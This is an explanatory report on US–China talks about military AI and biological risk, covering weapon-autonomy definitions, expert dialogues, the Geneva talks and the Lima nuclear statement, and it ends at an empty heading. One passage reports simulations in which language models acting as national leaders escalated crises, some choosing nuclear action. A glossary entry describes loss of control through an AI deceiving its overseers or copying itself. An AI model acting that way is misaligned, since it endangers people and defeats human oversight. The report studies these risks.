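# US–China cooperation on military AI and AI-enabled biological risk

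## What the two countries are trying to agree on, and how agreement can be measured

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence and each other's main military rival. Their experts have discussed how to keep AI from causing an unintended war or a mass-casualty attack since 2019, and their governments have done so, with interruptions, since 2023. As of December 2026, the governments have an official dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They have agreed in principle on an incident channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that Presidents Trump and Xi have an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions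 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Military AI and the ways it can cause harm

Military AI covers very different uses of AI by armed forces. Much of it is decision-support software, which collects sensor data, ranks possible targets and proposes a course of action to an officer. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US plan for linking the data of all its forces, has three stages: sense, make sense and act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) places AI at the center of the "make sense" stage. Contractors have already built applications that assign tasks to drones and propose the steps from finding a target to striking it.

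The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon strikes only what an operator has chosen, as a homing missile does when a crew fires it at a particular ship. These are US definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An American and a Chinese diplomat could therefore both accept a limit on them and have different weapons in mind. The line between autonomous weapons and decision support is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

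Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. AI can have a role in it without making the launch decision, for instance by sorting early-warning data. One of the five lines of effort in the US data-linking plan is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A promise that a person will make the launch decision therefore does not rule out AI shaping what that person sees in the minutes before. More generally, human control is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision. Its strength depends on which decision it covers and on how much the person can know and change.

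One danger between rivals is that a malfunction can look like an attack. The Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written by two of its fellows, gives the example of one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with another country's ship. The other country's commander has to guess whether anyone ordered the collision. The drone ship has no captain aboard to answer the radio, and even its owner may need time to check the logs to find out. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes such accidents from "unintentional conflict". In unintentional conflict, uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave keeps states from signalling clearly to each other, which makes fighting more likely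 even though neither side wants it.

AI can also make decisions faster than people can review them. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine envisages a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, and that it expects a faster tempo of operations. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, which describes future operations rather than current ones. But an operator who has only seconds to cancel a machine's action has little control over it, and if both countries automate, an error by one may draw an equally fast response from the other.

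Researchers have tested how language models behave in such a role. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five off-the-shelf models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises with cyberattacks and invasions. All five escalated early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models in 2025, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These were text simulations, and later systems have since replaced the models. The results are a reason to test AI advice before relying on it in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of how likely a real war is.

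The third danger is that a terrorist group or a lone attacker could use AI to break into one country's military network, and that country might blame its rival.

Biology belongs mostly under this last heading. AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI helps someone, usually a person or group outside any government, cause a deliberate or accidental biological catastrophe. It still concerns both states because neither can contain it alone. A contagious pathogen released in one country can reach the other. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its trained parameters, and its developer can't control it in either country. Synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on orders and customers, protects less if a refused buyer can order abroad. An outbreak of unknown origin would also invite accusations between governments that already distrust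 each other. Both states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a rule against private misuse would not require either to give up a weapon it openly seeks.

The CNAS paper nonetheless describes military AI, rather than biology, as the most tractable issue on the list, because both governments share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation. It argues that distrust over COVID-19 complicates any talks on biological misuse.

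### What each state's own policy allows

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is an elastic word, and nothing in the phrase obliges a person to approve each shot. The directive is more exact about machinery and paperwork:

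- A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets of an approved weapon triggers a new review.

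Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming materiel, such as missiles. The directive does not apply at all to autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, but attack software or an unarmed surveillance drone could start a crisis just as a missile could.

The rule did not change in 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It also calls for faster adoption of AI, for systems that are reliable and controllable, and for commanders to remain accountable. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defense secretary, warning of the risks of a rapid update and asking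 what would offset them if the new text compressed testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended in early September. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon issued a revised directive, so the description above is based on the January 2023 text.

Other signs suggest that the Pentagon is moving quickly. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robotic systems, which should reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Daily practice can also differ from written policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which covered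 officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said that their requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in use. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, a rival could not tell from the published American rules alone how closely American project teams follow them.

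China has taken a different route. In a working paper of July 2022 for the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, it proposed to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and to prohibit only the former. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it;
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task;
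- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns through interaction with its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

In the same paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, humans can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the law of war. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, which would make the prohibited class very small. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target. A drone that finds and strikes its own targets but has a working off switch would not be prohibited.

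The same drone could also pass the American review. The United States regulates how its officials approve such weapons, and China has proposed banning a category of them, but neither policy forbids a weapon just because it selects and attacks targets by itself. A joint statement supporting "human control" would therefore require little change from either country unless it specified which decision a person must make, who must make it and how much time they must have.

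### Channels, and the theory of confidence-building

Official dialogue, or Track I, takes place between government representatives acting in their official capacity. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together experts and former officials who cannot bind their governments. Diplomats call it Track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a private capacity. After an official meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of what happened. The two readouts can differ in what they include and how firmly they state it, so a claim that appears in only one is weaker evidence of agreement than a claim in both.

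So far, the United States and China have mostly sought confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as notifications or exchanges of information, that lower the risk of misjudgment without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish these measures, which involve transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which involves agreed limits and reductions.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good Cold War example. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, but it did not require either navy to give up any vessels. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

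In theory, such measures work by reducing uncertainty. States do not know each other's capabilities or intentions well, and in a crisis they assume the worst plausible case. Rules of behaviour make normal conduct predictable, so abnormal conduct is easier to notice and a mistake might be recognised as a mistake. Shoker and colleagues add some practical advantages: the measures are often voluntary, involve fewer parties than a treaty, can start small, and are easy to revise as the technology changes. However, governments can drop them just as easily. States also dislike revealing much about what their forces can do, and with software there may be little worth revealing short of the software itself. The CNAS paper concedes that China's poor record on earlier bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, is a reason for vigilance, but it still favours talks.

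### Five levels of agreement

News reports use "agreed" for anything from an informal remark to a treaty with inspections. The scale below, created for this report, distinguishes these cases. Neither government uses it.

| Level | What has to exist | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discussed | Both sides took up the matter in a meeting | At Reykjavik in 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and signed nothing |
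| 2. Stated in parallel | Each government announces a matching position on its own account | In autumn 1991 George H. W. Bush and then Gorbachev announced withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty |
| 3. Written in a shared text | Both governments issue the same words | The joint statement at Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
| 4. Turned into a procedure | Particular offices must do particular things at set times | The 1988 agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches |
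| 5. Checked in practice | Each side can find out whether the other complies | Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

An understanding stays at the first level if only one government has described it, however firmly. It reaches the second when the two governments' readouts match, but the third requires common wording. The levels measure how firmly the two governments have committed themselves, not how much they have achieved. The parallel announcements of 1991 took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service, whereas the shared sentence of 1985 took out none. A level can also be lost, as happened when New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

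AI differs most from the older cases at the fifth level. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could accept such a reading. No comparable instrument exists for an AI system, and researchers cannot yet examine a model's internals and show, to everyone's satisfaction, what it will do. A promise of human control is even harder to check, because one side would have to establish whether a person in the other side's command post understood a recommendation and was free to refuse it.

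## 2019 to 2026: unofficial dialogues on military AI

American and Chinese experts began working on these problems in 2019, more than four years before the two governments held their first official talks on AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run the best documented of these experts' dialogues. Another series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, has focused on the testing of military AI. Both are Track II dialogues, so even a text that every participant signed would not reach the first level of the five-level scale until officials took it up.

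### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, described its origins in a webinar with members of both teams (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). The Go-playing program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. The two governments had little trust in each other and hardly discussed the subject. Meserole and his colleagues feared that misunderstandings about each other's AI programs could lead to a conflict that neither country wanted. They started with only two countries because, in his reading of history, norms against nuclear proliferation had emerged bilaterally and then spread.

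Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI at a Beijing forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funded the talks, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). During the pandemic they met online. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

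Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, heads the American team. Xiao draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend each round. Some are close to the armed forces. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 14 authors, including two academics from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and two retired senior colonels.

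Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China will field AI without knowing how unreliable it is, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and Chinese planners can reason the same way. The memos weakened that argument because each team could see that the other understood the dangers, but they could not show whether the other country's army acted on that understanding.

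The teams also worked through scenarios, many written by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She began with simple hypotheticals, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, and wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Later, when the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to understand how an AI error in a conventional war could lead to escalation. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because they showed which dangers each side worried about most.

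The teams published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely. Their later research is more open about where they differ. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. Initiation: a system fails technically, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way.
2. Action: the military platform does something that the other state can observe.
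3. Effect: people, infrastructure, military equipment or the environment suffer harm.
4. Response: the harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates, possibly with AI-enabled platforms that can fail in turn.

Three other members of the dialogue wrote replies to Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar. Kahl proposed that the two armed forces notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects. He also wanted a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, warned that in many systems with a nominal human in the loop, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Xiao was more doubtful about the politics, arguing that the two countries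 were in a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and would need to rebuild some basic trust first.

### Same words, different meanings

The dialogue's other main product is its glossary, which came out in three instalments. The teams published their first definitions in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 more terms about AI risk, and then defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). Each side released one more entry around the start of 2026.

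The teams agreed on which words to define, but each wrote its own definitions. The result is therefore two glossaries, although Forrest has called it a common glossary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticised the dialogue for not finalising an agreed version. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terminology, said at the Brookings webinar that consensus was not the only aim and that the experts also wanted to find out why their definitions differed.

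The table compares three entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) with the Chinese texts. The last Chinese entry comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it | An "unacceptable" one has five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it; an "acceptable" one may be highly autonomous but stays under human control |
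| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether the action is lawful; the weapon is tested and the operators are trained | People confirm at critical points, such as target verification, targeting and before a strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or replicates itself | The system does not follow human-intended objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it; extremists obtaining weapons knowledge through AI also counts |

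Suppose a Chinese drone that chooses its own targets sinks an uncrewed American boat by mistake, and Beijing tells Washington that the drone was under human control throughout. By the Chinese definition this could be true, because an operator was able to stop the drone at any time. An American official might well take it to mean that a person had chosen the target and conclude that the attack was deliberate, in which case an honest message would have made the crisis worse.

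"Meaningful human control" could mislead because the Chinese definition concerns when a person confirms, whereas the American one concerns what the person knows. An operator who presses "confirm" three times in a few seconds might satisfy the Chinese definition but not the American one. A crew that carefully studies an area, then releases a weapon that picks its target there an hour later, could claim meaningful human control under the American definition, although nobody confirmed the strike. If both governments promised to keep meaningful human control, each could accuse the other of breaking the promise while believing that it had kept its own. The phrase also has little standing in either military. The Chinese experts wrote that it is not an official military term, and the Americans took their definition from two scholars because the Pentagon's rule uses the phrase "appropriate levels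 of human judgment" instead.

The last entry in the table matters for any incident channel. An American official warned of a "loss of control" in China might think a system had escaped its operators and start isolating military networks. The Chinese sender might instead mean that terrorists had used a chatbot to learn how to make a biological weapon, in which case police and health authorities would need the warning most. The Chinese authors noted that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI, so even two Chinese officials might use it differently.

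### Thailand: how to prove an accident

In May 2024, at the same time as the first official talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts from the other series met in Thailand. The main account, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, relies on American participants, including Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who did not want to be named. Their descriptions of Chinese reactions are therefore one side's impressions.

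The former official described a tabletop exercise between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The players had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and nobody had intended the attack. They soon realised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe such a claim. A government that has just killed a foreign pilot has every reason to call it an accident, whether or not it was one. It would need to have done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand to give the other side an independent reason to believe it.

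According to the former official, the Chinese participants had come to discuss broad principles, but the exercise convinced them that principles would not be enough. The group then moved on to details, though not always smoothly. When they discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%. The Americans objected, and he asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former official was not sure whether the Chinese official was joking.

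The experts next considered how to investigate an accident. Neither country was likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so they looked for a common standard that each country could apply to itself. The country that owned the weapon would investigate, find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. Neither side would have to open its bases, but each would still have to trust the other's findings.

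Earlier in the series, the experts had worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they put their views in writing. Translation was part of the problem, since the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform". He was probably referring to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, which came out of a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts, though DefenseScoop did not name the organisers of the talks.

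The testing work probably led to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), since the subject and timing both fit. The document summarizes a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024. Its 22 practices include testing a system under conditions as close as possible to those in which it will operate, and looking for hazards again before moving it to a new setting. It also recommends that test plans identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, and that large language models get particular attention because of their known limitations.

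The practice on accidents is weaker than the discussion in Thailand might suggest. Under it, governments and international agencies would only "consider establishing" standards for investigating serious incidents, and a government could accept that wording without changing anything. The American participants planned to turn next to AI and chemical and biological weapons.

### What reached the governments

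Participants give the talks some credit for the presidents' decision in November 2023 to open an official AI dialogue, and for the presidents' statement in Lima a year later on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The evidence that Track II influenced the 2023 decision is the opinion of a participant, who had an interest in the answer. This unnamed member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the summit's list of results without Track II, because officials on both sides first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The group's American members met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards, and former officials briefed their old colleagues informally. These contacts show that officials could hear the group's ideas, but not whether the ideas changed anyone's mind.

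The Lima case is stronger because there is a dated text. In April 2024, seven months before the presidents met, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams shared the understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later said he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. But the order of events does not prove that the experts caused the statement. Washington had already promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it did not need the dialogue to supply the idea. CNAS attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". The dialogue's most plausible contribution was to give American officials an early sign that Beijing might accept such a sentence.

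Forrest went further and said at the webinar that the progress on nuclear weapons had come from the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the teams published the first instalment only eleven weeks before Lima, and neither version has an entry on nuclear command and control.

Influence in the opposite direction, from governments to experts, is much easier to document. The American team copied its definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Chinese team took its two categories from China's 2022 working paper and based much of its entry on loss of control on an AI safety framework that it treats as a policy reference. The glossaries are therefore better evidence of what each government already thinks than that the experts have influenced either government.

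It is also unclear how far the move from principles to details has spread in China. In the June 2026 collection from Xiao and colleagues, Sun advised the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He does want more detailed work on nuclear risk, with weapon systems and conflict scenarios broken down into separate steps, and he sees a role for scholars and retired officers in preparing it. Sun's dialogue is not the one that met in Thailand, but his advice to officials is much more cautious than the former American official's account of a Chinese side won over to the "nitty-gritty" would suggest.

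### Objections to the talks

The participants acknowledge that they cannot bind the armed forces. When a journalist asked the Brookings panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider answered that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, defended the arrangement in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He argued that governments can deny responsibility for what the experts propose, so the experts can try out ideas that officials could not safely raise. He added that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. These are fair reasons to hold the talks, but the hardest step is getting an army to change its procedures, and that requires someone with authority to take up the idea.

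Chinese experts may not be free to depart from the official line. There is some evidence of this in the glossary, whose entry on autonomous weapons closely follows China's diplomatic position, including the argument that general bans could undermine legitimate defence. Schneider also saw an imbalance, because the United States had published and discussed its policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. The organisers say that working through scenarios gets participants away from their scripts. The Chinese participants did disagree in public on at least one subject. Lu Chuanying said that he did not expect current methods to produce AI as capable as humans across the board, stressing that this was his personal view, and Xiao replied that Chinese scientists were divided on the question. However, disagreeing about a forecast is much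 safer than disagreeing about PLA policy. Even when Chinese participants repeat the official line, the exchange can be useful if the American side learns what its terms mean.

*China-US Focus* argues that foreign-policy and military people have dominated recent AI dialogues, with too few technical experts and company representatives, and that this has narrowed the discussion to geopolitics. That seems a serious gap for talks about testing, because engineers would know which promises anyone could keep. There are some signs of change. The Chinese glossary group included a professor of intelligent science, and the head of Alibaba's AI governance center joined a discussion of Track II in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026).

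Finally, participants may give away secrets. The former official in DefenseScoop's article assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. But a careless remark about how an American system fails could help an opponent deceive it. Kahl acknowledges in his reply to Sisson that the transparency needed to build confidence may create security vulnerabilities. He suggests exchanging testing principles and documented processes, but not code. That would protect the most sensitive material, though a government trying to prove that its drone had fired by mistake might need to show the software and logs it had withheld.

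## November 2023 to November 2024: the first official talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met on November 15, 2023, at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. American and Chinese experts had already been discussing it for four years. Over the next twelve months, officials from the two countries met once to discuss AI, in Geneva, and the two presidents endorsed one sentence on nuclear weapons, in Lima.

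### Woodside: an agreement to talk

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI. In it, both leaders affirmed that their governments needed to talk about making AI safer and about the dangers of advanced systems. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) reports that China's foreign minister told reporters the two sides had agreed to establish government talks on AI, but he did not mention risk. He listed the talks under global governance, alongside climate change. Both governments dealt separately with the military contacts they were resuming, such as telephone calls between theater commanders. The AI talks therefore began on a civilian track, and neither government had promised that they would cover weapons.

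It was also unclear which agency would represent China. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, warned that Chinese agencies were pushing different approaches to AI and that Beijing had sent mixed messages about which agency would lead on AI diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration wrote most of the domestic rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had just led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit. Huang and his colleagues advised Washington to learn how China regulates AI before seeking any binding agreement, because domestic rules would shape how companies build AI more than treaties would.

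Some Chinese researchers also wanted to start with easier subjects than weapons. In a January 2024 article, which CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University saw more room for agreement on crime, terrorism and ways of identifying AI-generated video than on arms control. They noted that the United States had recently removed a clause on human control of nuclear launches from its international declaration on military AI. They thought it did so because nuclear forces are sensitive and inspections would be difficult. In November 2024 the presidents affirmed much the same principle, without provision for inspections.

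### Geneva: two delegations and two agendas

Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, with officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), his delegation came from six bodies:

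- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy;
- the Cyberspace Administration;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

The Chinese list, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, matches the American one. Neither includes a defense ministry, a health ministry, or anyone from the armed forces. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for building American nuclear warheads, was also absent. The delegates could still have raised nuclear command or dangerous pathogens, but the people who would have to carry out a commitment on either did not attend.

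The two governments described the same meeting quite differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each country's approach to AI safety and risk management | Technological risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries, provided that AI is safe, secure and trustworthy | Economic and social development, with AI that is "people-centered" |
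| International rules | Continue to build a global consensus on safe AI | Work toward a global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and suppression" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |

The quotations in the Chinese column come from Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Neither government's account mentions nuclear weapons or military AI.

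The two sides neither planned nor published a joint text. The day before the talks, the White House had announced that the delegations would exchange views on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by the Singapore research institute RSIS, observed that both countries had set low expectations.

Even with more ambition, the two governments would have struggled to write a joint text on AI risk. China wanted relief from American export controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department administers. Washington regarded the controls as a matter of national security and was considering whether to extend them to AI models. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), by two Tsinghua scholars, predicted that the United States would not loosen them soon. It also said that the two countries worried about different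 things. American advisers listed uncontrollable weapons and interference in democracy among the main risks of AI, while China stressed national security and social stability. The governments would have had to choose between these lists or include both, and China had little reason to sign a text that left out its complaint about chips.

China could also get much of what it wanted by attending the talks, even without an agreement. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence and to show that it was a responsible power.

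Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva talks had no significant results, but said that both sides had identified critical areas for further work. The two readouts do not name any such areas, so the talks reached only the first level of the five-level scale. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press at the time that the real test would be whether the talks continued. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the two governments had not held a second round when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

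### Lima: the nuclear sentence

The same newsletter probably overstates the Geneva meeting's role when it says the meeting produced the Lima statement. Sullivan recalled that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. If so, the negotiations were already under way when the presidents met at Woodside, six months before Geneva.

China's public position gave little sign of an agreement. In early May 2024, a State Department official urged Beijing to match the 2022 American commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. RSIS considered this urgent because China's arsenal was growing quickly, from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in early 2024, compared with 3,708 for the United States. In September, China declined to endorse a non-binding declaration in Seoul that humans should make the key decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Fortune,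 *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted a similar principle. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan replied that only the Chinese could explain their decision, as the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records.

The presidents met on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The two governments issued no joint communiqué, but publishing the same sentence in English is just enough to reach the third level of the scale.

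The Chinese text, as reported by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which is roughly "should maintain by-humans control [of] nuclear-weapon-use decision" word for word. Grammatically, it could also mean that the countries should uphold an existing decision to have humans control nuclear use, but the foreign ministry's English version supports the American reading.

The commitment is weaker than many summaries suggest. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would state it as an agreement, but in the readout the presidents only "affirmed" a "need". Neither promised to do anything by a certain date. The readout mentions AI in the surrounding paragraph but not in the sentence itself. A short Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds the words "instead of AI".

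The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, but commentators have also described it more broadly. GZERO Media wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) that humans would make any decision to "deploy" nuclear weapons, which could include moving them to a new base. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua fellow from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has described the principle as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which could include control of a missile in flight. The American pledge of 2022 was broader than the sentence. It promised a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

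This leaves a lot open:

- **Early warning.** An AI system may detect a launch, judge whether it is an attack and estimate where the missiles will land.
- **Targeting advice.** AI may draw up the options for retaliation, rank them and predict the enemy's response to each.
- **Delivery systems.** After a person has ordered a strike, a missile or an uncrewed submarine may choose its own route and perhaps its exact aim point.
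- **Conventional strikes.** An autonomous drone may attack a radar or a missile submarine with ordinary explosives. The other country could take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.
- **Verification.** The two countries exchange no data and allow no inspections, and neither has to report a breach.

The sentence does not define "human control" or specify who must exercise it, which could be a president, a general or a submarine crew. A leader might approve a standing order in peacetime for a computer to retaliate if an attack destroyed the capital. One government could then argue that a human had made the decision, while the other argued that nobody controlled the weapons when they were launched. The statement has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

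### The sentence on military AI

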